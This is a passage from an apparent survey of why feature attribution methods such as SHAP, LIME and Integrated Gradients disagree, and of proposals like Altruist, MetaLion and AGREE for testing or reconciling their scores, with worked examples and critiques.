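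Each score is accurate for a different change in x. Lowering x from 1 to 0.9 reduces the output by 0.004. The slope at the input gives an estimate of 0.003 for this drop, while a tenth of the Integrated Gradients score gives 0.099. Lowering x to 0 reduces the output by 0.993, which is exactly the Integrated Gradients score and about 30 times the score from gradient times input.

### Methods as local approximations

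Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a general account of such differences. They show that eight common methods all fit a linear formula g to the model f on altered copies of the input x₀. Each method chooses the g that minimises

average over ξ of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)

where ξ is a random alteration and ℓ is the error. The coefficients of g are the scores. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, meaning the altered copies they use, and in whether g has to match the model's outputs or its slopes.

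| Method | How it alters the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (a version of LIME for continuous data) | Adds random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Slopes |
| Gradient | Adds noise that shrinks towards zero | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies the whole input by a number very close to 1 | Slopes |
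| LIME | Sets random features to zero, with more weight on copies close to the input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Sets random features to zero, with the Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Changes one feature at a time | Outputs |

When the model is linear, the three methods that add noise return its weights, and the other five return the weights multiplied by the input. These are the two lists in the credit example. Han and colleagues found the same two groups when they explained a neural network that predicts countries' life expectancy from 20 features. The groups also match the COMPAS results, where the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients.

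But the grouping explains only part of the disagreement on COMPAS. In seven of that study's 15 pairs of methods, both methods belong to the same group. Only one of the 15 pairs had no negative rank correlations, so at least six of those seven had some.

Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation is best on every neighbourhood. Let d be the largest error, over all inputs, of the best possible linear formula. However well an explanation fits the model on one neighbourhood, its largest error on some other neighbourhood is at least d. This is because the explanation is itself a linear formula, so its error must be at least d at some input, and therefore on any neighbourhood containing that input.

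Any straight-line approximation of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) between the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 1 is off by at least 0.24 somewhere. The tangent at the input is almost exact nearby but off by 0.96 at the baseline. The line from the baseline to the input, whose slope is the Integrated Gradients score, is exact at both ends but off by 0.48 near x = 0.32.

The theorem doesn't show that the neighbourhood with the large error matters to anyone. An applicant who could shorten a loan by a few months has no reason to care how the model treats a loan of zero months. If the model is linear, d is zero and the theorem doesn't imply a large error in any neighbourhood.

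The choice of neighbourhood also determines which method does best on a test, as Picard and colleagues proved for linear models. Han and colleagues found the same with the life-expectancy network. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the output if the ranking is good. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did better when they set those features to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did better when they added random noise.

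To help people choose a method, Han and colleagues propose that an explanation of a linear model should, at minimum, recover the model's weights. On continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME meet this standard. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input would meet it without the multiplication by the input. Han and colleagues recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion only for features that are either on or off.

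This standard favours people who want to know how the model would respond to a change. An applicant who asks why their risk is above average instead needs the weights multiplied by their own values. A better argument against removing continuous features is that removal tests the model at only two values of each one. For example, f(x) = sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so removing x by setting it to 0 doesn't change the output, even though the slope at x = 1 is about −3.14.

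### One model and five ways to remove a patch

Even a single method can give opposite results on the same model if the replacement for removed features changes. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) showed this in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, using about 450 satellite radar images from 11 floods and a network that marks flood water in them. They scored a patch by replacing it and measuring the average drop in the predicted probability of water across the rest of the area that the network had marked as water. A positive score means the patch supported the prediction.

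They compared five replacements:

- the lowest pixel value
- the average background value
- a random constant typical of the surrounding pixels
- a patch from another image
- the patch's own pixels in shuffled order.

Replacing patches with the lowest value gave nearly all of them positive scores, with dry land scoring higher than water. Water looks dark on radar, so a replaced patch on dry land looked like water, which disrupted the network's prediction. Shuffling kept the pixel values but broke up the edges, so the highest scores fell along shorelines. The other three replacements gave similar maps because most of the pixels they drew on were background.

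In a group of images with wide rivers, the average background value gave water positive scores and land negative scores, but shuffled pixels reversed both signs.

Patch size also affected the scores. Squares 128 pixels wide produced larger scores than squares 8 pixels wide because they removed more of the image. A large square over a narrow river also covered its banks, so the same stretch of water could get different scores from large and small squares.

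Schlegel and Hänsch then tested faithfulness on 44 images by removing patches in order of their scores and checking how well the network still found the water. No replacement method was consistently best. Maps made with the lowest value did poorly, since removing their top-scoring patches hardly affected the prediction. Maps made with the average background value did well on some groups of images and badly on others. Shuffling did well where the water was in small fragments, but the researchers suspect this was a coincidence, because those patches contain a lot of shoreline.

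The test also had to replace the regions it altered with something, and that choice affected the result too. When the researchers first used random noise, the network identified every altered region as water, so they instead replaced water with average background and background with average water.

### Whether disagreement is a defect

Some researchers want to reduce disagreement. Krishna and colleagues argue that practitioners have little evidence about which explanation to trust when methods conflict, and suggest developing new methods from shared principles to prevent these conflicts. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. The need is clearest when an explanation has legal consequences. A lender who could choose among conflicting explanations after seeing them could send the applicant the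 least embarrassing one, and the applicant wouldn't know the others existed.

Elangovan and Ting argue that methods needn't agree, because they compute different things. They would rather find out which models give similar results under several methods than average out the disagreements. Han and colleagues likewise say that two conflicting explanations can each be accurate in their own neighbourhood. Forcing methods to agree could hide useful information. For the sine function with a baseline of 0, leave-one-out, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give x a score of 0, and only the gradient shows that the output is changing quickly at the input.

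Sarpong and Commey take the stricter view that a conflict is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a treatment of absent features and a set of altered inputs. Otherwise, it reflects those choices. This seems too strict, because a conflict can also be informative when the methods differ in a known way. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero give identical scores for every linear model, so the gap between 0.034 and 0.993 proves that the model isn't linear.

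Still, a disagreement between methods reveals only a little about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that common explanations aren't informative unless we assume the model is fairly simple or robust. The model's output could rise and fall any number of times between the baseline and the input, and the methods could still give scores of 0.034 and 0.993.

An applicant who receives a single list of reasons can't learn even that much, so disagreement is a defect for this use. Lenders can limit the harm with existing methods if they choose the question, baseline and method before anyone sees the scores.

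## Testing the sign of each score and removing those that fail

When explanations of the same prediction conflict, one response is to check each score against the model and discard those that fail. In *Altruist*, Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2022) propose doing this by testing only the sign of each score.

*Truthful meta-explanations for local interpretability of machine learning models* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, motivates the test with a story. A bank turns down a loan applicant and gives her a chart of scores, which shows that her co-applicant's income of $1,000 made little difference. She replaces the co-applicant, a friend, with her mother, who earns $1,200, and expects a slightly better result. The model's output doesn't change, and she stops trusting both the explanation and the model. The test makes this kind of change to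 the input and checks the model's output before anyone sees the chart.

### The truthfulness test

The test runs the model twice, once with a single feature raised slightly and once with that feature lowered slightly, while the other features stay the same. A score is truthful if the output responds both times as the score implies, and untruthful otherwise.

| Score | Output when the feature is raised | Output when the feature is lowered |
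|---|---|---|
| Positive | Must rise | Must fall |
| Negative | Must fall | Must rise |
| Zero | Must stay the same | Must stay the same |

Suppose a model's output is 0.7, and a feature with the value 1 has a score of 0.5. Raising the feature to 1.21 raises the output to 0.85, but lowering the feature to 0.85 leaves the output at 0.7. The score is untruthful because lowering the feature should have lowered the output.

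Some features have no truthful score. If the output falls whether the feature goes up or down, as it does at the top of a peak, positive, negative and zero scores all fail.

The software picks the size of the change at random, based on how widely the feature varies in the training data, and keeps the new value between the lowest and highest found there. For text, it can only delete a word, so it runs only one check per score. A positive score passes if deleting the word lowers the output. Liu and colleagues use a similar check in their Faithfulness Violation Test, but only on the feature with the largest score.

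*Altruist* gives the example of a support vector machine (a type of classifier) that detects fake banknotes from four features: variance, skewness, kurtosis and entropy. The classifier gives one note an 81.45% probability of being fake. LIME gives the variance a negative score and permutation importance gives the entropy a positive one, and each score fails both checks.

| Feature and score | Change | Probability should | New probability |
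|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, negative | 0.38 to 0.74 | Fall | 93.49% |
| Variance, negative | 0.38 to 0.02 | Rise | 56.46% |
| Entropy, positive | −0.45 to −0.08 | Rise | 71.19% |
| Entropy, positive | −0.45 to −2.23 | Fall | 97.57% |

The changes to the variance are small, about 0.13 of its standard deviation, but the last change to the entropy is 0.85 of its standard deviation.

In another example, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features converted into a probability) gives a note a 47% probability of being fake. The note's kurtosis is already the highest in the data, so the researchers can only lower it. Lowering it from 17.92 to 16.77 cuts the probability to 8.01%, and they reject LIME's score for kurtosis. The paper calls that score positive, but a positive score would have passed, so it was presumably negative.

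Outputs rarely stay exactly the same, so the test needs a tolerance δ. In *Altruist*, δ is 0.01 and applies only to scores of zero, which pass if the output moves by no more than that. The 2023 paper lowers δ to 0.0001 but applies it to every score. If x⁺ is the input with the feature raised, a positive score passes the first check when

f(x) − f(x⁺) < δ

The formula allows a tiny movement in the wrong direction. It also passes a score of any sign when the output doesn't move at all, which contradicts the paper's table of rules. Under the formula, the score that disappointed the loan applicant would count as truthful.

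### How Altruist removes failing scores

Altruist presents the test results as a debate in which each argument attacks the one before it:

1. The explanation can't be trusted.
2. The explanation can be trusted.
3. At least one score is untruthful.
4. This feature's score is truthful.
5. The output didn't respond to a change in this feature as the score implies.
6. The test made the change, and the output responded as expected.

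Argument 5 fails only if the score passed both checks, and argument 3 fails only if every score is truthful. The program works back from the end of the debate to decide whether argument 1 stands.

The paper illustrates this with a model that predicts whether a journal will accept a PhD student's paper from his age, weight and height. The model gives him a 75% chance, and LIME scores the three features 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The score for weight fails both checks, so no argument rebuts argument 5. Argument 4 therefore fails for weight, so argument 3 stands, argument 2 fails and the explanation can't be trusted. Altruist removes the score for weight and runs the debate again. Every objection is now rebutted, so the student gets an explanation with scores for age and height only.

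The debate adds no evidence, since its verdict matches that of simply checking whether every score passed. But the program can write out the arguments as sentences, which a chatbot could use to tell the student why the score for weight is missing. He is then less likely to assume that a missing score means no effect.

If a user supplies explanations from several methods, Altruist tests them all and chooses the one with the fewest untruthful scores, without combining scores from different methods. Mollas and colleagues tried this with LIME, SHAP and permutation importance on three datasets: 1,372 banknotes with four features, 270 heart patients with 13 features, and 1,000 people from an income census with 80 features. The table gives the percentage of untruthful scores. The "own weights" of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, come from a procedure similar to permutation importance.

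| Dataset | Model | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance | Model's own weights | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | Logistic regression | 49.74 | 37.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Banknotes | Support vector machine | 41.09 | 56.45 | 29.19 | – | 25.91 |
| Banknotes | Random forest | 91.56 | 77.90 | 87.54 | 91.27 | 74.00 |
| Banknotes | Neural network | 39.89 | 47.85 | 17.26 | – | 14.43 |
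| Heart disease | Logistic regression | 61.71 | 51.79 | 38.46 | 0.00 | 36.87 |
| Heart disease | Support vector machine | 59.20 | 48.60 | 46.21 | – | 40.91 |
| Heart disease | Random forest | 76.61 | 75.98 | 84.87 | 73.87 | 66.10 |
| Heart disease | Neural network | 58.86 | 47.58 | 69.23 | – | 43.73 |
| Income | Logistic regression | 18.54 | 23.96 | 17.18 | 0.00 | 13.56 |
| Income | Support vector machine | 25.23 | 12.05 | 10.79 | – | 10.06 |
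| Income | Random forest | 70.01 | 13.08 | 24.83 | 62.61 | 13.08 |
| Income | Neural network | 21.51 | 26.64 | 17.89 | – | 14.66 |

On average, 43.79% of the three methods' scores were untruthful, compared with 29.4% of the scores in the explanations Altruist chose, before it removed any. Altruist could not have done worse than any of the three methods, because it always picks the explanation with the fewest untruthful scores. Using the best of the three methods for each model and dataset would have given 32.6%, so choosing separately for every prediction lowered the share by only about three percentage points.

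For random forests on the banknote and heart disease data, the three methods had failure rates of 76% to 92%. If the output always moved consistently, randomly guessed signs would fail only about half the time. But a forest's output changes in steps, so a small change to a feature often leaves the output unchanged, and *Altruist* then fails any nonzero score. The 2023 paper warns that the test doesn't suit models with poor probability estimates, such as decision trees.

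### Slopes and contributions

The logistic regression's own weights always pass because the test compares each score's sign with the slope's, and each weight has the same sign as its slope. A score that measures something other than the slope can be correct and still fail.

Take f = 2x, where x is 5 on average and 3 for this input. The average output is 10 and the output here is 6, so SHAP gives x a score of −4. This score is right, because the low value of x put the output 4 below average. But raising x raises the output, so the test marks the negative score as untruthful.

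For any linear model, SHAP's score for a feature is its weight times the distance from the average:

φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score has the same sign as the slope when the feature is above its average and the opposite sign when it is below. If half of the values are below average, half of the correct SHAP scores fail the test. A logistic regression isn't quite linear, but its slopes never change sign either, so the result should be similar. The 37.30% failure rate for SHAP on banknotes therefore doesn't show that SHAP miscalculated anything.

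Permutation importance has the opposite problem, because its scores can pass the test without describing direction. They are nearly always positive, since shuffling a feature rarely improves a model's predictions. All of them passed for the logistic regression on banknotes, probably because all four of the model's weights happened to be positive. On heart disease, 38.46% of them failed.

Mollas and colleagues anticipate the objection about SHAP. They explicitly assume that a score describes a monotonic relationship, in which the output keeps moving in one direction as the feature rises, or that users will read it that way. They accept that SHAP doesn't guarantee such a relationship but argue that people assume it anyway. Neither paper tests this on users, though the interviews by Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi give it some support, since the mistakes they describe include ones about how to act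 on a score. This argument justifies warning readers about the −4, but not treating it as an error in the explanation. If Altruist removed the −4, a reader who wants to know why the output is below average would lose a correct answer.

For readers who want to know which way the output will move, the sign of a score can be misleading in nonlinear models too. For example, if f(x) = x² − x and the baseline inputs have an average of 0 and an average square of 0.64, then the output at x = 1 is 0 and the average baseline output is 0.64. SHAP therefore gives x a score of −0.64, although the slope is +1. If the model is ax² − x instead, the score and the slope have opposite signs for every a between 0.5 and about 2.8, which covers about 31% of models when a comes from a standard normal distribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* derives a lower limit of 25% for a family of models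 like these.

The same paper also tested real networks. It trained ten for each dataset, moved one feature at a time up and down by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted which direction gave the higher average output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

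### Building one explanation from several

Altruist keeps one method's explanation and discards the others, even if they have truthful scores where the chosen one fails. The 2023 paper introduces a method called MetaLion that can use them all. It first tests every score from every method, then measures how strongly the output responds to each feature j:

average change = ½ ( |f(x) − f(x⁺)| + |f(x) − f(x⁻)| )

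Here x⁺ and x⁻ are the inputs with feature j raised and lowered. MetaLion goes through the features from the largest average change to the smallest. Comparing scores by absolute value, it gives the first feature its largest truthful score, and each later feature its largest truthful score that is no bigger than the one before, so that features with stronger effects tend to get bigger scores. A feature with no truthful score gets zero.

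The preprint *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2022) works through an example with three methods and five features. The table lists the features in the order MetaLion handles them.

| Feature | Average change | Method A | Method B | Method C | Truthful scores | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.2 | All three | 1 |
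| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 and −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | None | 0 |

Feature 3 shows MetaLion's advantage over plain averaging. Methods A and B both give it a score with the wrong sign, so the average of the three scores is about +0.27, while MetaLion keeps the −0.4 from method C. For feature 4, all three methods give positive scores that fail the test, so MetaLion gives it zero. But the zero also fails, because the output moved by 0.01 on average when feature 4 changed, which is 100 times the 2023 paper's tolerance.

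The sizes of the final scores are harder to defend than their signs. The 1 comes from method A, the −0.4 from method C and the 0.1 from method B, and the three methods may not use the same scale. The combined scores also generally violate the sum rule, even if each method's own scores satisfy it.

The limit on size has a gap too, because the published procedure uses a score of any size if it is the feature's only truthful one. If method C had given feature 3 a score of −4, feature 3 would have ended up with four times the score of feature 2, despite its smaller effect on the output.

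### Results on four datasets

Mollas and colleagues tested MetaLion on four kinds of data:

- readings from 14 engine sensors, used to predict how long the engine will last
- 12 features of bank customers, used to decide credit card applications
- satellite images of buildings, used to detect hurricane damage, with an average of 29.71 segments per image
- reports on brain scans, used to identify strokes, with an average of 48.25 words per report.

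The experiments used three networks trained on each dataset: a linear one, a deeper one designed for the data, and a more complicated version of the second. MetaLion's inputs were explanations from Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and LIME, plus a set of random scores. The table gives the average number of untruthful scores per prediction for the second network, at the default tolerance of 0.0001. The mean is the plain average of the four inputs.

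| Dataset | Features | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LIME | Random scores | Mean | MetaLion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 14 | 4.09 | 7.41 | 11.46 | 8.34 | 7.77 | 2.87 |
| Credit cards | 12 | 4.45 | 4.26 | 6.49 | 5.59 | 4.25 | 1.36 |
| Hurricane images | 29.71 | 18.09 | 15.35 | 20.73 | 19.29 | 17.18 | 11.70 |
| Medical reports | 48.25 | 4.31 | 4.17 | 4.33 | 5.16 | 3.54 | 0.50 |

MetaLion had the fewest untruthful scores on every dataset, and also for the third network. The preprint reported 63% fewer than the input methods and 54% fewer than other ways of combining them. The journal version gives 66% and 64%, which its results support. The other combinations were the mean, the median and inXAI, which weights each method by measures such as stability.

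The reductions behind these averages vary widely. Compared with the four inputs, MetaLion cut untruthful scores by 94% for the third network on medical reports but by only 25% for the third network on hurricane images. The comparison also includes the random scores, which nobody would use as an explanation. The average reduction is about 51% when MetaLion is compared with the best single input for each network and dataset.

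LIME did worse than random scores on three of the four datasets. On the engine data, 82% of its scores failed, far more than random signs would. Noise alone can't explain that failure rate, so LIME may be measuring something other than the slope. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* found LIME better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients at predicting directions on simple tabular data, so its poor result here may depend on the data or the settings.

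More complicated networks didn't consistently produce more failures. Liu and colleagues found that sign errors became more common as they added layers to text classifiers. But for Integrated Gradients, going from the second network to the third raised failures from 4.31 to 5.16 on medical reports and lowered them from 4.09 to 2.22 on engines.

On medical reports, raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.0001 reduced Integrated Gradients' untruthful scores from 21.2 to 4.3 per report. For most of the roughly 17 words that made up the difference, deleting the word must have changed the output by less than 0.0001, so its score passed despite having the wrong sign. The drop also shows that the experiments followed the formula and not the table of rules, because under the table a higher tolerance would count more outputs as unchanged and so fail more of the non-zero scores.

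Ignoring tiny effects is reasonable, since a word that barely changes the output can hardly mislead anyone about what to change. But it makes a low failure count on these reports weak evidence that a method gets signs right in general. Mollas and colleagues recommend their default because a tolerance of 0.01 makes it hard to tell methods apart, while zero tolerance counts trivial errors as failures.

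### Why adding random scores helped

Mollas and colleagues also removed one input at a time to see how much each contributed. When they left out either LIME or the random scores, the mean, median and inXAI did slightly better, as one would expect after removing bad explanations, but MetaLion did worse. In the preprint, MetaLion's untruthful scores per prediction on the credit card data with the second network rose from 1.36 to 2.37 when they removed the random scores.

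The researchers take this as evidence that MetaLion can cope with noisy inputs. But random scores contain no information about the model, so their values can't be what makes an explanation more faithful. They help because each one is another guess at the sign. If every real method gives a feature a negative score and the random score is positive, MetaLion can test both signs and keep whichever passes.

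The two extra model runs are enough to determine the right sign. If the output rises when the feature goes up and falls when it goes down, the score should be positive. If MetaLion were given one explanation that scores every feature +1 and another that scores every feature −1, it would find a truthful sign for every feature that has one. The attribution methods would then be needed only for the sizes of the scores.

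The engine data suggest that MetaLion was already close to this limit. Suppose that the random scores were equally likely to be positive or negative, and that neither sign could pass for m of the 14 sensors. Random scores would then fail on all m of those sensors and on half of the rest:

m + (14 − m)/2 = 8.34

This gives m ≈ 2.7, and MetaLion's explanations had 2.87 untruthful scores.

Random scores also have random sizes. On the credit card data, they saved about one feature per prediction from removal, and that feature's score can have the right sign but a size unrelated to the model. The truthfulness test can't detect this because it ignores size, but the infidelity measure could.

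The comparison with other methods has a related weakness, because the same test both selects and grades MetaLion's scores, while the other methods' scores are not selected with it. Every non-zero score MetaLion keeps has already passed, so its low failure count mainly shows that at least one of the four inputs usually had the right sign. A fairer comparison would choose the scores with one set of changes and grade them with another, or use a separate measure of faithfulness.

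The paper does report two other measurements, stability and consistency, and MetaLion was not the best method on either. Consistency is how similar a method's explanations are for the three networks trained on the same data. On the credit card data, MetaLion's consistency was 0.36, the lowest of the eight methods, compared with 0.51 for the mean and 0.88 for inXAI, which is designed to do well on this measure. Its stability for the second network was 0.74, compared with 0.79 for the mean and 0.83 for random scores. Neither result shows that MetaLion is unfaithful, since a faithful explanation can be unstable and different networks may need different explanations.

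### The cost in coverage

MetaLion's explanations are often shorter than those it starts from, because it gives zero to any feature without a truthful score. The effect is largest on hurricane images, which have an average of 29.71 segments. At zero tolerance, Integrated Gradients scored every segment, but an average of 19.7 scores per image failed, leaving about 10 truthful ones. MetaLion gave non-zero scores to an average of 16.67 segments per image, all of them truthful.

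The other 13 segments got a score of zero, which matches the 13.0 failures the paper reports for MetaLion at this tolerance. The counts also match on engines (2.92 zeros and 2.9 failures) and credit cards (1.38 and 1.4), so all of MetaLion's remaining failures are features it had scored zero.

With no tolerance, a score of zero can't pass the test, since the output would have to change by less than zero. The default tolerance makes little difference on the images. With it, MetaLion gives nonzero scores to 17.74 segments, leaves about 12 at zero, and has 11.7 failures. Altering nearly any of the zero-scored segments changes the output, so almost every zero fails the test, although Mollas and colleagues write that replacing an untruthful score with zero is "most likely correct".

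The explanation would be more faithful if it left those segments blank, as Altruist does. It would then cover about 60% of the image and contain no scores that failed the test. Scoring the other 40% as zero instead adds the claim that those segments had no effect, which is usually false.

The removed features can also be important. MetaLion measures the average change for every feature, but a feature with a large change can still score zero. If either raising or lowering an applicant's income would sharply lower the output, neither sign passes the test and income scores zero. A more informative explanation would report the average change and say that the output falls in both directions, which MetaLion could do with what it has already calculated.

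### Two changes per feature

The test checks only one higher value and one lower value of each feature. A score could pass because raising an applicant's income by $5,000 improves the network's output, even if raising it by $2,000 would make the output worse. The score would then mislead an applicant who made the smaller change.

Mollas and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that making only two changes per feature keeps the test fast, makes it practical to use inside MetaLion, and saves energy. *Altruist* reports that checking an explanation took 0.05 seconds on average, though its models were small. They also say that trying more values would increase the computation exponentially when there are many features, but this is true only if the test tries combinations of features. If it changes one feature at a time, trying 20 values for each takes ten times as many model runs as trying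 two. The experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* used 20 values for each feature they checked. For a loan decision with 12 features, this would take 240 runs instead of 24, which is practical for most models. Mollas and colleagues plan to look at values in between in future work.

Changing features one at a time also ignores dependencies between them. The 2023 paper acknowledges that neither MetaLion nor the methods it builds on account for these dependencies. In the earlier model f = 2a + bc, with all three features at 1, scores of 0.5 for b and c pass the test because raising either feature raises the output, but scores of 0.01 or 100 would pass for the same reason. The test doesn't show that b and c contribute only together, or how much removing both would lower the output.

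Even correct scores can fail the test when a feature's range is limited. Mollas and colleagues found this when they tested the linear networks' own weights, which should always pass. The weights passed on the other three datasets, but on hurricane images an average of 0.51 segments per image failed at the default settings. The test changes all the pixels in a segment together, and a pixel can't get any brighter once it reaches the maximum.

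In the paper's example, three pixels have values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 and weights of 0.2, 0.05 and −0.35. The average weight is negative, so brightening the segment should lower the output. When the test adds 0.2 to each pixel, the third one stops at 1 after rising by only 0.1. This halves its negative effect, so the output rises from 0.469 to 0.472 and the test rejects a correct score. Such errors were rare for the linear network and are far too few to account for the 11.70 failures MetaLion had on the second network.

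## Averaging methods, dividing the inputs and training for agreement

MetaLion settles disagreements between methods by testing the sign of each score and keeping one that passes. Researchers have also reconciled methods without testing individual scores, by averaging the methods' scores, explaining the model separately in regions where the methods agree, or training models so that the methods agree.

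### Averaging the scores

The simplest consensus adds up the scores that m methods give a feature and divides by m. Bhatt and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong the result can be. If φ* is the best possible explanation of a prediction and φ¹ to φᵐ are the explanations from the m methods, then

‖φ* − average of φʲ‖ ≤ average of ‖φ* − φʲ‖

where ‖·‖ measures the distance between two lists of scores. The averaged explanation is therefore never further from the best one than the methods are on average.

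The result doesn't show that averaging does better than using one method alone, although Bhatt and colleagues conclude that it does. Averaging helps when some methods score a feature too high and others too low, because their errors then cancel. Suppose a feature's correct score is 1 and three methods give it 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9. The average, 1.5, has an error of 0.5, five times that of the best method. If the third method had given 0.1 instead of 1.9, its error would still be 0.9, but the average would be 0.9, with an error of only 0.1.

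The case for averaging thus depends on the methods' errors being at least partly independent. The table shows the effect of shared error. Each method has a typical error of 0.5. In the last column, part of that error (0.3) is common to all the methods, and the rest (0.4) is specific to each method. The two parts are independent, so their squares add up to the square of the total error, 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5².

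| Methods averaged | Typical error, all independent | Typical error, part shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

Averaging more methods cannot bring the last column below 0.3. Shared errors are likely in practice because many methods use the same baseline or fill in missing features the same way. In the earlier sine example, leave-one-out, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all missed how quickly the output was changing at the input, so their average would miss it too. Methods that agree can also miss the same causal effects inside language models.

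The result also assumes that a single best explanation exists. In the worked example f = 2a + bc, two of the four methods give b a score of 1 and the other two give it 0.5. The average, 0.75, matches neither the effect of removing b nor an equal share of the interaction. The averaged scores for a, b and c are 2, 0.75 and 0.75, which add up to 3.5, although the output is 3.

But the average is more accurate at the broader task of predicting the effect of removing any set of features, with a mean squared error of 0.11, compared with 0.14 for Shapley values and 0.29 for leave-one-out. The result depends on the choice of methods, though. Adding another method that gives b and c scores of 1 would move their averages to 0.8.

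### Simpler and smoother averages

An average of several explanations can be harder to read than any one of them. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, one method scores two features −1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. Each explanation puts all the credit on one feature, so its complexity, measured by the entropy of the scores, is 0. The averaged scores are −0.5 and 0.5, which have a complexity of 0.69, the highest possible for two features.

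They propose two procedures for finding a simpler consensus. One starts from each method's explanation and moves it towards the average, one feature at a time, for as long as complexity keeps falling. It also starts from the average and moves towards each explanation, and it returns the simplest result it reaches. The other procedure takes every pair of explanations, finds the simplest mixture of the two,

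wφⁱ + (1 − w)φʲ, with w between 0 and 1

and then repeats the search on the mixtures.

On one image of a handwritten digit, the simplest explanation from a single method had a complexity of 3.69. The step-by-step procedure lowered this to 3.58 and the pairwise procedure to 3.21. Spreading the credit equally over about 40, 36 and 25 pixels, respectively, would give the same values.

Under the entropy formula, the pairwise procedure can produce a mixture simpler than both explanations only by cancelling scores with opposite signs. For example, mixing scores of 1 and 0.5 with scores of 1 and −0.5 in equal parts gives 1 and 0. The procedure thus lowers complexity by shrinking the scores of features whose sign the two explanations disagree on. A reader may take the resulting zero to mean that the feature had no effect, which neither procedure checks by running the model.

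Bhatt and colleagues also average over inputs instead of methods, to make explanations more stable. They explain a prediction by averaging the Shapley values of the input's nearest neighbours in the training data, giving closer neighbours more weight. This cut the average change in scores between nearby inputs from 0.16 to 0.07 on a dataset about income, and from 0.47 to 0.31 on records of hospital patients.

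Some of that stability may come from making the explanations less faithful. For the earlier model f = max(x₁, x₂), averaging attributions over neighbours on both sides of x₁ = x₂ would split the credit between the two features, even though only the larger one determines the output at each neighbour.

### Weighting the methods

A plain average gives a poor method as much influence as a good one. Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, weight each method by how well it agrees with the others. They first convert scores to ranks, because methods use different scales. Each method's confidence Aᵢ is its average agreement with all the methods, itself included, and the consensus rank of a feature is

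Σ AᵢRᵢ / Σ Aᵢ

where Rᵢ is the rank that method i gives the feature. (The weights cancel in the formula as printed in the paper, which leaves a plain average, but the text makes the intention clear.)

Suppose methods A and B rank income first and method C ranks it fourth. Agreement is 0.9 between A and B, 0.3 between each of them and C, and 1 between any method and itself. The confidences are then 0.73, 0.73 and 0.53, and income's consensus rank is 1.8, compared with 2 for a plain average. The weighting helps if A and B are right, but it moves the consensus further from the truth if they share an error and C is right.

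AGREE can use any measure of agreement, including the six from Krishna and colleagues. Pirie and colleagues also propose a new measure, case alignment, which tests whether the five predictions with the most similar explanations under one method also have similar explanations under another. On film reviews with 500 word features, the overlap between methods' top features was often close to zero, but case alignment stayed fairly high.

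Pirie and colleagues present this as robustness to large numbers of features, but case alignment doesn't require two methods to rank the same features highly. If one method always produced the exact reverse of another's ranking, the distances between predictions would be identical under both, so case alignment would treat the reversed method the same as an exact copy.

To test the consensus, they used its weights in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts an outcome from the five most similar past cases. They reasoned that good weights should improve its predictions. Case alignment matched or beat plain rank averaging on seven of eight datasets when weights were computed separately for each prediction, but it brought no real improvement when one set of weights was used for the whole model.

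The evidence is weak even for single predictions. Compared with no weights, case alignment did better on two datasets, worse on three and equally well on three. Some test sets were also tiny. The accuracies for wine are all multiples of 1/18, so the gap between 0.83 for case alignment and 0.78 for plain averaging is probably one test example. The test also measures whether the weights help predict real outcomes, not whether they describe the neural network they came from.

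*Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* (Pirie, 2025) describes a later version of the method that no longer bases its weights on agreement. Because agreement captured the quality of an explanation only indirectly, the new weights measure robustness, meaning whether a method's scores change in step with the input as it moves gradually towards another case of the same class. The weighted average and the plain mean had the best infidelity scores of the strategies tested, ahead of the median and of picking the most robust method. The two performed similarly when the methods were equally robust, because equal weights give a plain mean.

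Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025), in *WISCA*, weight predictions instead of methods. Their consensus explains a whole model. It rescales each method's scores to run from 0 to 1, multiplies them by a weight for each prediction, and averages over predictions and methods. For a classifier that gives a class a probability p, the weight is

π(p) = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

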